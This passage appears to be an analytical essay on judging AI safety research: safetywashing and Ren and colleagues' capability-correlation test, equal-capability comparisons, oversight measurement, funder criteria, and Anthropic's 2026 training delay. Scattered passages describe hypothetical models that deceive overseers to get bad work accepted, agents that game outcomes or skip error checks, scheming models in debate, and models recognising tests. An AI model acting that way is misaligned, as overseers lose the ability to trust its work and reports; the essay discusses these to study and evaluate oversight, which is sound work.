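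Redundancy can reduce the benefit as well as the harm. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on their main benchmark by about August 2027 if the current trend continues. If so, a dataset that improves the same skill mostly brings the benefit forward by some months. In the example at the start of this section, two months added 18 months' worth of research, so a short head start could still be valuable, but only if it falls just before the danger and a developer uses it for safety.

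Researchers could measure the spillover directly by training one copy of a model on conceptual data and another on an equal amount of unrelated data, then comparing the two on AI research tasks and tests for scheming. The critic has asked for examples of narrow skills improving without a more general mechanism behind them, but the Ainu case is only imagined.

A good benchmark can speed up capability work. Conceptual reasoning has lagged partly because nobody had a reliable score to train against, and Chen and colleagues' agents show how quickly automated researchers can raise a score once one exists. The group restricts access to its main dataset, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offered an early version on request for AI safety and related research. This restriction makes it harder for other companies to train on the data, but Anthropic helped develop the benchmarks, so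 at least one leading laboratory already knows how to build them.

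## Safetywashing: capability gains reported as safety gains

Researchers often argue that a method makes models safer by reporting a higher benchmark score. If more capable models score higher on that benchmark anyway, the result doesn't show whether the method improved safety or only capability. Safetywashing means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

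### The word and its history

"Safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The LessWrong post *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a butterfly preserve in California and many millions advertising it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment as the field attracted more money and attention. One company was already describing its plan to train models to use every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do harm, but knew about it only from the company's website. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

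Safetywashing is harder to identify than greenwashing. Outsiders can measure a company's emissions, but AI researchers don't agree on what makes a model safe. Someone who sees biased answers as a safety problem may sincerely describe a fix as safety work, while someone who worries mainly about extinction calls it safetywashing. Without a shared test, people can use the word to dismiss research they dislike.

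Dan Hendrycks replied to Scholl by recommending a questionnaire asking researchers to explain how their paper reduces extreme risks. A critic expected people to fill it in as a formality, and worried that it would push researchers with nothing to say about safety into claiming some benefit. Two years later, Hendrycks and his colleagues tried measurement instead in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which uses the word for presenting techniques as safety research when they improve safety no more than they improve other properties of a model.

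Writers on governance have since broadened the term "safetywashing". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to organisations that disclose information or satisfy formal metrics without making their systems meaningfully safer. In that sense, a company can safetywash without any capability gain.

### Lies, mistakes and incentives

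In the plainest case, a company calls a result safety while knowing it is a capability gain. Ren and colleagues think companies often do this for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators, but they don't show what anyone at a particular company knew. Courts may eventually examine such questions. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, relays a report that eight US states have sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety. No court has tested the allegation, and it concerns the product's safety, not the relabelling of capability research.

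People can also report capability gains as safety gains by mistake. BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, has two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. In the other kind, the text contains the answer, so a model that reads well will find it. BBQ includes the second kind as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues describe this as a common mistake.

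It is easy to mistake capability gains for safety gains. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that a system that is better at recognising objects misclassifies fewer of them, and a model that gets more facts right is less likely to mislead its users. Both improvements prevent some harm. The paper compares AI with cars, whose engineers learned to consider the "second collision", between the passengers and the inside of the vehicle. Better brakes prevent some crashes, but seatbelts protect people in the crashes that still happen.

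Researchers may also have an incentive to present capability gains as safety gains, even when nobody lies or misunderstands the work. A researcher who wants to improve mathematical reasoning can emphasise its possible use in oversight when applying to a funder that pays for oversight research, and everything in the application may be true. Ren and colleagues add that people tend to accept a paper as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even if they would have seen the same paper as ordinary capability work had it come from someone else.

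A reader usually can't tell which of these happened, but can still check whether the evidence supports the claim.

### Measuring how closely a benchmark follows capability

Ren and colleagues test whether a safety benchmark ranks models in much the same order as capability benchmarks do. The test has three steps.

1. **Make a table of capability results.** Each row is a model and each column is a benchmark, such as mathematics or medical knowledge. The researchers rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate.
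2. **Reduce the table to one score per model.** They find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. A model's value on it is its capability score.
3. **Compare the rankings.** They rank the models by capability score and by safety score, with higher meaning safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation. It is 100% if the two orders match, −100% if one reverses the other, and around zero if they are unrelated.

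Here is the calculation for five invented models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 55 | −0.35 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 65 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.35 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 2.12 | 70 | 50 |

The maths scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so A's score of 20 becomes −1.5, and its knowledge score also becomes −1.5. With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of about 0.71, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.5 − 1.5), or about −2.12. The component captures 92.5% of the variance in the two columns.

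For n models, the rank correlation is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

On truthful answers, only B and C swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On jailbreaks, they add up to 26, so the correlation is −30%. Someone who trained a more capable model could expect a better truthfulness score without working on truthfulness, but couldn't expect a better jailbreak score without working on jailbreaks.

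### Which benchmarks follow capability

Ren and colleagues used the scores of 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The first principal component of those scores captured about 71% of the variance, so a single number describes much of the difference between these models. The researchers counted a safety benchmark's correlation with that number as low if it was below 40%.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
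|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by a model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Public votes between two chatbots | 62.1% |
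| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of social groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

MATH, a mathematics benchmark that counts toward the capability score, has a correlation of only 61.5% with that score. Chatbot Arena follows general capability about as closely, which supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's doubts about counting preference training as safety work.

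The results for calibration show how a small choice of metric can matter. RMS calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, had one of 95.5%. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This version assumes that a model reports the same confidence for every answer. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration, but scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model has worse calibration but a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work well for comparing calibration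 methods on a single model, but it misleads people who use it to compare the calibration of different models.

### The published version and newer models

The version Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, differs from the longer preprint. It covers 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks, and the first component again captures 71% of the variance. It includes no results for MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena and doesn't use the 40% cut-off. It uses GPQA as one of the capability benchmarks rather than as a test of oversight.

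Many results are similar in the preprint and the published version, including those for ETHICS, TruthfulQA, sycophancy and WMDP. But the results for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for power-seeking and unethical behaviour, have opposite signs. Their correlations with capability are between −46% and −53% in the preprint and between 46% and 55% in the published version. Since the sizes are so similar, the scoring was probably reversed in one version. Until we know which, we can't tell from these results whether more capable models did better or worse.

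The preprint's correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. Even if the models were unrelated, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because eight of the models belong to a single family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The large correlations are convincing, but a benchmark just above the cut-off may not really differ from one just below it.

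Nobody seems to have repeated the whole test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) comes closest, with 18 models and several benchmarks for AI agents. Its first component, which combines safety and capability scores, captured 48.7% of the variance, and the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. The researchers therefore don't infer that models have a single underlying level of safety. Leaving out Meta's models also changed the component. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in a small group of models disappeared in the full set.

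*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents choose harmful options, found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their Chatbot Arena ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the most willing to choose harmful options, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but did much better on safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability ranked models similarly, while those meant for the same safety property often did not.

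These newer results mostly concern different tests, so they don't contradict the high correlations for TruthfulQA or MT-Bench. They suggest that scores on tests of models' behavioral tendencies correlate less with capability than scores on tests of their knowledge. Ren and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their data but warned against assuming it would hold for any new benchmark.

### What a correlation across models doesn't show

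The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and several of his co-authors work, went too far in its review of 2024 by treating the correlations as evidence about much of the existing work that people call safety research, rather than only about its benchmarks.

In the five-model example, a researcher might find a way to train C that raises its truthfulness score from 40 to 55 and leaves its maths and knowledge scores unchanged. C would then be more truthful without being more capable, even though the benchmark has a 90% correlation with capability across models. Existing models differ in size, data and training all at once, so the correlation across them doesn't show what happens when someone changes only one of these.

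Training can even reverse the correlation between capability and performance on a safety test. Ren and colleagues tested whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. More capable models tended to refuse less often among base models, which had only been pretrained (a correlation of −25%), but more often among chat models (55%). A developer who saw only the second figure might think that capability alone had solved the problem.

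A property that improves with scale can still be necessary for safety. The published paper treats a strong correlation with capability as good news, because ordinary progress may then fix the problem, and it recommends looking for training methods that make safety improve with capability. This seems right if the improvement comes soon enough. If models can do serious damage at a capability score of 5 but don't become reliably truthful until 7, people need a way to improve truthfulness earlier or some other protection in between. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that capability may improve a safety property without fully solving the problem.

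The paper's stronger argument is that research time is limited, and work on a problem that scaling will soon fix makes little difference, even if the problem is serious. But a correlation among models from 2024 is weak evidence of how later models will behave, especially once they are capable enough to recognise a test.

Low correlation with capabilities doesn't guarantee quality either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues mention a more realistic case, a benchmark with too few questions to detect small changes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* offers a more charitable explanation for disagreement between safety benchmarks, which is that a word like "safety" covers several different things.

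WMDP gives better safety scores to models that know less about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so its scores have a negative correlation with capability almost as strong as QuALITY's positive one. A company could improve its WMDP score by making a model more ignorant of science, though not by making it generally smarter. A researcher who removes dangerous knowledge therefore still needs to show that the model has kept the rest of its knowledge.

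The answer can also depend on which capability the researchers measure. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and distracting sentences to language tests, has a published correlation of 37.0% with mathematics and 70.8% with general knowledge. The first correlation would count as low under the preprint's cut-off, while the second would be well above it.

### The same model with and without the method

Researchers can test whether a method improves safety by applying it to one copy of a model but not another, then comparing the two at equal capability. Both copies should start from the same weights and get the same amount of computing power. If the method also changes capability, researchers can compare versions from different points in training that have the same capability score.

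That isn't always possible, because even the weakest version trained with the method may be more capable than the strongest one without it. Researchers can then train several ordinary models of different sizes and measure how much safety normally improves with capability:

adjusted safety gain = measured safety gain − (capability gain × usual safety gain per unit of capability)

If each unit of capability usually brings 5 safety points, a method that adds 2 units of capability and 14 safety points has an adjusted gain of 4. A second method that adds 6 safety points and no capability has an adjusted gain of 6. The second method does more for safety at a given level of capability, although its unadjusted gain is smaller. The adjustment assumes that safety rises with capability at a steady rate, and becomes unreliable when a method produces a model much more capable than any in the comparison.

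*Safin-1.5* (2026) applied a safety-training method to a model called Safin-1 and cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 2.10% to 0.35%. The rate on a second set stayed at 0.25%. When the same method was applied to a modified version of Safin-1, the first rate fell only from 2.10% to 1.20%, and the second rose from 1.00% to 1.25%. *Safin-1.5* reports that general capabilities were broadly retained, with some differences between the two starting models.

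This is much better evidence than a comparison between two companies' models, because most other differences are absent. The first set of jailbreaks resembled the ones used in training, however, so the fall on that set is less surprising. *Safin-1.5* also reports large improvements against kinds of attack left out of training, which matters more. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, likewise concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

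Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep following a rule to hold the model constant. Researchers testing image classifiers on corrupted pictures once used measures that adjusted for differences in accuracy, but later work drifted towards simpler measures on which more accurate models could score better. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, such as RMS calibration error. These are the safer choice where they exist, but many properties have no such benchmark, and a controlled comparison on an imperfect one is still informative.

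Comparing systems at equal capability isolates a method's safety gain but leaves out any acceleration the method causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika's externality test covers only the part of that acceleration that appears as increased capability.

### Oversight research and its accuracy scores

Ren and colleagues are especially critical of scalable oversight. Because scores on GPQA and QuALITY rise so closely with capability, they argue that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers to questions. They also think people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for work that only makes models better at mathematics.

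The correlations support only part of this criticism. They show that more capable models answer GPQA questions better on their own. Researchers use such questions in debate experiments because the answers are known, which lets them measure whether a judge does better with the debate than without it. If the judge and debaters stay the same, differences between models can't explain the result. So capable models' high scores on GPQA don't make debate a capability method.

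But the criticism applies to experiments that report only the final model's accuracy. PGR has this problem because any gain in accuracy raises it, whatever the cause. A better experiment could separate the causes, as an invented example with 1,000 answers shows.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the overseer accepts | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 200 | 120 | 60% |
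| Method that improves the model | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Method that improves the overseer | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Both methods reduce the number of errors that get past the overseer. The first does so only by reducing the number of errors the model makes, and the overseer is as easy to fool as before. This helps users today, but it would help much less with a model that was trying to get bad work accepted, because that model could produce more of the errors the overseer misses.

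Wen, Zhong and colleagues came close to this comparison by measuring both the judges' mistakes and the model's correctness. McAleese and colleagues also measured the overseer directly in their tests of CriticGPT.

To test whether better oversight produces a safer model, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with ordinary human ratings and one with assisted ratings, and match them on tasks that everyone can check. They would then compare the copies on tasks where the researchers could see the answer but the overseer couldn't. A lower rate of hidden errors or deception in the copy trained with assisted ratings would be evidence of safety progress. Higher accuracy on the checkable tasks would be a capability gain to report alongside it.

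### Averages and worst cases

Even an equal-capability comparison can mislead if it reports only averages, because one very bad failure can matter more than thousands of small ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that when a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, a safety researcher should be most interested in the other 0.1%.

For example, one system might make 10,000 mistakes at $10 each in a million tasks, for a total of $100,000. Another might make only 1,000 mistakes, but one of them costs $10 million. The second system is ten times as reliable on average but does about a hundred times as much damage. A benchmark of 1,000 random tasks would almost certainly miss the expensive mistake. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

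Averages are even less informative when there are attackers, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. The correlations found by Ren and colleagues fit this argument. More capable models tended to do better on ANLI, a fixed set of tricky language questions (a correlation of 81.5%), but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, against an attack that searches for a string of text to break a model's safeguards (−28.4%).

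Likewise, an overseer that judges 95% of ordinary answers correctly may be useless against a model that has learned which answers make up the other 5%. Ansh's proposed test, which uses models built to undermine the overseer, could measure how often wrong answers get through. That would be better evidence about the risk from a deceptive model than another percentage point of average accuracy.

Safety papers may not often report worst-case or adversarial results. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, one person checked ten alignment papers and found such results in four. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the estimated share of papers reporting worst-case or adversarial results ranges from about 17% to 69%.

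A strict demand for worst-case evidence would also be impossible to meet, because a general-purpose model can receive an effectively unlimited number of inputs, and the paper accepts that no finite set of tests can cover them all. Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but the paper uses this only as an analogy, because AI researchers lack the stable conditions and failure records that make such a figure meaningful. Researchers can therefore claim that a method makes a model safer without being able to prove that the model is safe, so long as they limit the claim to the failures they looked for and how hard they tried to cause them.

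## Criteria for laboratories and funders

Funders and laboratory managers usually have to decide whether to support this research before there are results to compare, based on a proposal of a few pages or a request for staff and computing power. The seven questions below are a proposed way to make that decision, and no funder or laboratory has adopted them as a set. They come with the evidence to ask for and the ways an applicant could game them.

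### Which failure does the work address, and does it survive scaling?

An applicant should name a failure specific enough to count, such as "raters accept wrong answers that come with invented evidence" rather than "misalignment", and then show how often it happens in models of several sizes. If three models, each ten times larger than the last, fail on 30%, 17% and 8% of questions, ordinary progress will probably fix the problem soon, but it probably won't if they fail on 30%, 31% and 34%.

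In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly invites datasets on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse, and that resemble future alignment problems, such as those that might arise in automated research.

Some failures don't have a trend to measure yet. In the podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving, chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, expects a crucial change as models surpass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. Afterwards, he expects models to increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. A failure that begins at that point might not show up in any model available for testing today.

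For a failure like that, a funder can ask where the work fits in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how AISI's alignment team breaks such an argument into smaller claims and funds research on each. In a safety case based on debate, one claim is that honest arguments win once both debaters play as well as they can, and another is that training has reached that point. An applicant should be able to say which claim the project would support and what happens to the argument without it.

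An applicant can fake a flat trend by choosing trick questions that confuse large models, or by leaving out the newest models, so the funder should pick some of the models.

### Does safety improve at equal capability?

The applicant should compare the same model with and without the method at the same capability score, and say in advance which tests will measure capability. The easiest way to cheat is to choose a capability test that the method couldn't affect. For example, a team that improves a model's mathematics could report that its knowledge of history hasn't changed. A team can also spend much longer tuning the version with its method than the version without it. Both tricks are harder if someone without a stake in the result chooses the tests and both versions get the same amount of tuning.

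AISI makes the more demanding request for a benchmark of the quality of research advice, with evidence that scores on it are uncorrelated with the general progress that comes from verifiable rewards and more computing power. This request may be impossible to meet in full, since good research advice presumably depends on knowing a lot and reasoning well. A benchmark that came close would probably measure something narrower, such as whether the advice includes an honest account of its weak points.

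One past call for safety research excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better scores on standard tests. A critic pointed out that this rule would still admit a tool, or an insight into how models work, that helps capability more than safety. Funders therefore need to ask separately whether a proposal would speed up capability progress.

### Was it tried where the supervisor is wrong?

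Many methods are meant to work with fewer labels, which is useful but doesn't show that they work when labels are wrong. A method that matches its supervisor's accuracy using a tenth of the labels saves money. Whether it also helps with oversight depends on how the model does on questions the supervisor got wrong, so applicants should report the model's accuracy on those questions separately.

Researchers can only do this if they know something the supervisor doesn't. For example, AISI suggests hiding some of an agent's actions from the judge. It also asks for questions on which a dishonest system could win a debate with obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that an honest opponent can't efficiently point out.

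According to Pfau, developers by default train models on tasks that have automatic checks, use them on tasks that don't, and hope it works out. Researchers who propose to test their method only on checkable tasks with competent graders are relying on the same hope.

Because the applicant chooses the supervisor's mistakes, it can game the test by picking random or silly ones that make the test too easy. Mistakes collected from real raters are better. Someone outside the team should also keep the correct answers and limit how often the team can ask for a score, since Anthropic's automated researchers showed how repeated scoring lets a team tune its method to the test.

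### Would a developer do it anyway for profit?

To find out whether companies are already working on a method, a funder can look at what they have published and whom they are hiring, and ask someone who trains models at one of them. The funder can also consider how the method would affect sales. If it makes a chatbot noticeably better, several companies are probably working on it already.

Applicants may give different answers to different audiences. A team can tell a charity that nobody else will do the work and tell a company that the same work will improve the product. Asking to see both pitches is an easy way to check for this.

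A "no" isn't a recommendation in itself, because companies also ignore methods that don't work. A "yes" may only mean that companies would like to have the method, and they might still not get it working before it matters.

### Who will use it first, and for what?

The same grading model can help an auditor find mistakes or supply rewards for training the next model, so a proposal should name the first user, the task, and the date when other people get access. A letter from an audit team describing a specific use is much better evidence than a claim that the work "could help auditors". Applicants should also consider the harms that Guest and colleagues list besides acceleration, such as false confidence and better tools for a malicious owner.

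A laboratory could name its safety team as the first user and give the training team access the next morning. This would appear in internal access records, which outside funders will rarely see but evaluators working inside the company might. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and he wants a law requiring every frontier company to do the same.

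### What will be published, and to whom?

A project may produce a finding, a set of test questions, code and a trained model, and each may need a different audience. For each one, the applicant should list a date, an audience and the name of whoever decides, ideally someone who doesn't profit from the decision.

A company can use safety as an excuse to protect a trade secret or hide an embarrassing result. Academics have the opposite temptation, which is to release a recipe that will be widely cited and justify it as openness. At a minimum, researchers should tell the funder whether the method worked, even if they tell nobody else.

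### Which result would end the project?

An applicant should write down the threshold for stopping the project, the date it will be checked and the name of the person who will decide. For example, a project on copied mistakes might stop if, after nine months, the largest model repeats fewer than 2% of them without any special training. Applicants can easily game this by choosing a threshold that the project can't miss, or by redefining success when the date arrives. Holding back part of the money until an independent reader has checked the result makes both less attractive.

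Applicants will also hide bad news if reporting it can only hurt them. Reed, who interviewed Irving, points out that proof of a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down, moving resources to alternatives or ruling out an unsafe training procedure. A funder who agrees should promise to pay for writing up a failure properly.

### Two invented proposals

Suppose two teams each ask for £500,000. The first wants to train a better automatic grader for mathematics, which reads written solutions and marks the first wrong step. The team says the grader will replace 90% of human marking and calls this scalable oversight. The second team wants to study whether models stay truthful when their graders are wrong. It will use graders who share a common misconception, train models of four sizes on their grades, and count how often each model repeats the misconception on questions it answered correctly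 before training.

| Question | Mathematics grader | Truthfulness study |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure, and does it survive scaling? | Graders miss wrong steps, but larger models miss fewer | Models repeat their graders' mistakes; the four sizes will show the trend |
| Safer at equal capability? | Unknown; the team will report only how accurate the trained model becomes | The team compares copies of the same model trained on faulty and on correct grades |
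| Tried where the supervisor is wrong? | No; the problems have known answers and expert markers | Yes, throughout |
| Would a developer do it anyway? | Almost certainly | Only for mistakes that customers notice |
| First user and purpose | Any company training a reasoning model, as a source of rewards | Researchers deciding which training methods to trust |
| Publication | Code and trained grader, for everyone | Findings for everyone; test questions for researchers on request |
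| What would end it? | Nothing stated | The largest models rarely repeat the mistakes |

Given these answers, a safety funder should pay for the study and turn down the grader. Companies would soon have something similar anyway, so the grader probably wouldn't do much harm or much good, and the £500,000 could go to the study instead.

Suppose the team instead trained the grader to find errors that expert markers had missed, measured how many more errors people caught with its help, and gave it first to reviewers checking AI-written safety research. If the team also kept it out of model training for a year, a safety funder could reasonably support it, even though the underlying technology would be the same.

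If the planted misconception is too obvious, strong models will ignore it and the team will publish a reassuring result about a problem it never tested, which might be worse than running no study. If larger models stop repeating mistakes on their own, the study will have little left to fix, though that finding would be worth £500,000.

A successful study could also advance capabilities. If the team finds a training method that makes models disregard their graders' mistakes, companies could use cheaper, worse graders, as they could if weak-to-strong training succeeded. Whether the study is still worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from having less time before dangerous capabilities arrive. The break-even formula measures benefit and harm in units of one week of the field's safety progress in 2018. Suppose the study adds 2 units and the new method brings dangerous capabilities one day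 closer. The study then does more good than harm unless losing a week does more than 14 units of harm. If the grader adds 0.2 units and brings dangerous capabilities half a day closer, it breaks even when losing a week does 2.8 units of harm.

A funder who counts a lost week as 1 unit of harm should expect both projects to help, at least slightly. At 10 units, only the study helps. At 20, neither does, unless the team agrees to measure the problem without publishing a fix.

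### What funders do now

Funders choose which research to add to what companies already do. They can attach conditions to a grant but have little control over how a laboratory uses the results. Laboratories also decide who may use a model internally, when to release it and how much computing power each team gets. A funder can therefore get good answers about the failure, the supervisor's mistakes and the stopping point, but promises about the first user are worth much more from a laboratory.

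UK AISI's programme handles the early questions well. *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to projects that help prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, or help design systems that don't try. Under that rule, a proposal for the mathematics grader would need a much stronger justification than saving markers time.

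Questions about profit are harder for this fund because AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, help pay for it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The companies could be useful advisers because they know what they would build anyway, but they may also prefer to share the cost of research they would otherwise have funded themselves.

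OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a good reason to fund outside researchers, which is that having people elsewhere doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" will be especially important if the dominant methods don't scale as expected. This favours projects unlike OpenAI's own. The Alignment Project also offers successful applicants investment from private funders to speed up commercial alignment products. When a project attracts such investors, funders could reasonably ask whether it needed a public grant.

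The government planned a second round in February 2026, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It expects to offer other academic grants.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, sought a wider range of research. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* asked for technical research on the risk that AI systems pursue goals people didn't intend. The accompanying guide covered 21 research directions, including adversarial testing, model transparency and theory, with about a hundred example projects.

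In the discussion that followed, one researcher regretted that the call included so little work on training models to do what their developers intend, and wanted more on scalable oversight. A sceptic replied that companies would probably do the ordinary version of that work without help. The sceptic argued that companies will find the oversight techniques that improve capability, because these are easy to find, and won't use the rest, because the evidence that they reduce risk is too weak to be persuasive.

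MONA is a method for training AI agents that rewards each step according to how promising an overseer thinks it is, instead of rewarding the final outcome, so an agent gains nothing from a long plan to game the result. One defender of MONA conceded that it currently has an alignment tax and that companies have no reason to use it yet. But suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Bugs appear months later, and the developers fix them one at a time without noticing the common cause. An agent trained with MONA might write code with fewer of these bugs, but the company wouldn't know to try it because no one had noticed what the bugs had in common.

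The defender also thought companies couldn't wait until they needed the method to develop it, because someone has to work out how an overseer should judge each step, and a first attempt in the middle of a crisis would probably go badly. Debate similarly requires many small design decisions and expensive experiments. The sceptic was sympathetic to research showing that such a method has a very low alignment tax or prevents serious failures nobody can see. To the sceptic, work on using debate against models that scheme also seemed worth funding. The sceptic later admitted being at least somewhat wrong.

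The objection is convincing for the mathematics grader but much weaker for the truthfulness study, where the goal is to find failures that don't affect sales. A funder can make the profit question more precise by asking whether companies would get the method working in time, rather than whether they would want it.

Much oversight research needs models close to the frontier and a lot of computing power, so laboratories are better placed to do it than universities. Coefficient Giving has backed one large organisation outside the companies, Resolution. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Those conditions concern how fast Resolution grows, not what it finds. Resolution says it will use the money either to make progress towards more reliable alignment or to find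 evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative result would count as success.

Resolution is investing heavily in automating alignment research, so it matters what that automation is used for first. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, theorists joining the organisation worry that this work could raise general capability and leave less time. Their best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing capabilities and avoid automation research that might add to them. They also say that joining doesn't mean they endorse all of its other work. A major funder could ask Resolution to commit in writing to what the theorists expect.

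In a newer call, *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to take on critical safety problems "that no one owns". This focus on neglected problems should screen out much of the work companies would do anyway, although an applicant can make almost any project look neglected by describing it narrowly enough.

### What a laboratory can do: Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In November 2026, Anthropic used powers that no outside funder has when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the main reasons as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improving its alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports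 that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees have moved from capability work to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior capability leads, are following. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

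Amodei recommends a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and calls the 14-day version an experiment that may grow. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps build the next. Even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

The delay to pretraining probably has much less effect than it seems to. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress that leads to later models continues too.

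The waiting period does more, because it applies again to every new model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule while AI takes over AI research, the forecasters expect full automation of that research to arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and the forecasters generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

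Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day one. They explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate isn't independent confirmation, since they used the AI Futures Project's own model. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

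These decisions can be judged by more than the weeks lost. A reader of StanislavKrym's post objected that the announcement was more than a delay, because moving so many researchers to safety work is also costly. If those researchers produce good work, the six weeks could be worth far more than two or three extra days. There is little available evidence for this. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the total doesn't show how many were serious or whether alignment improved.

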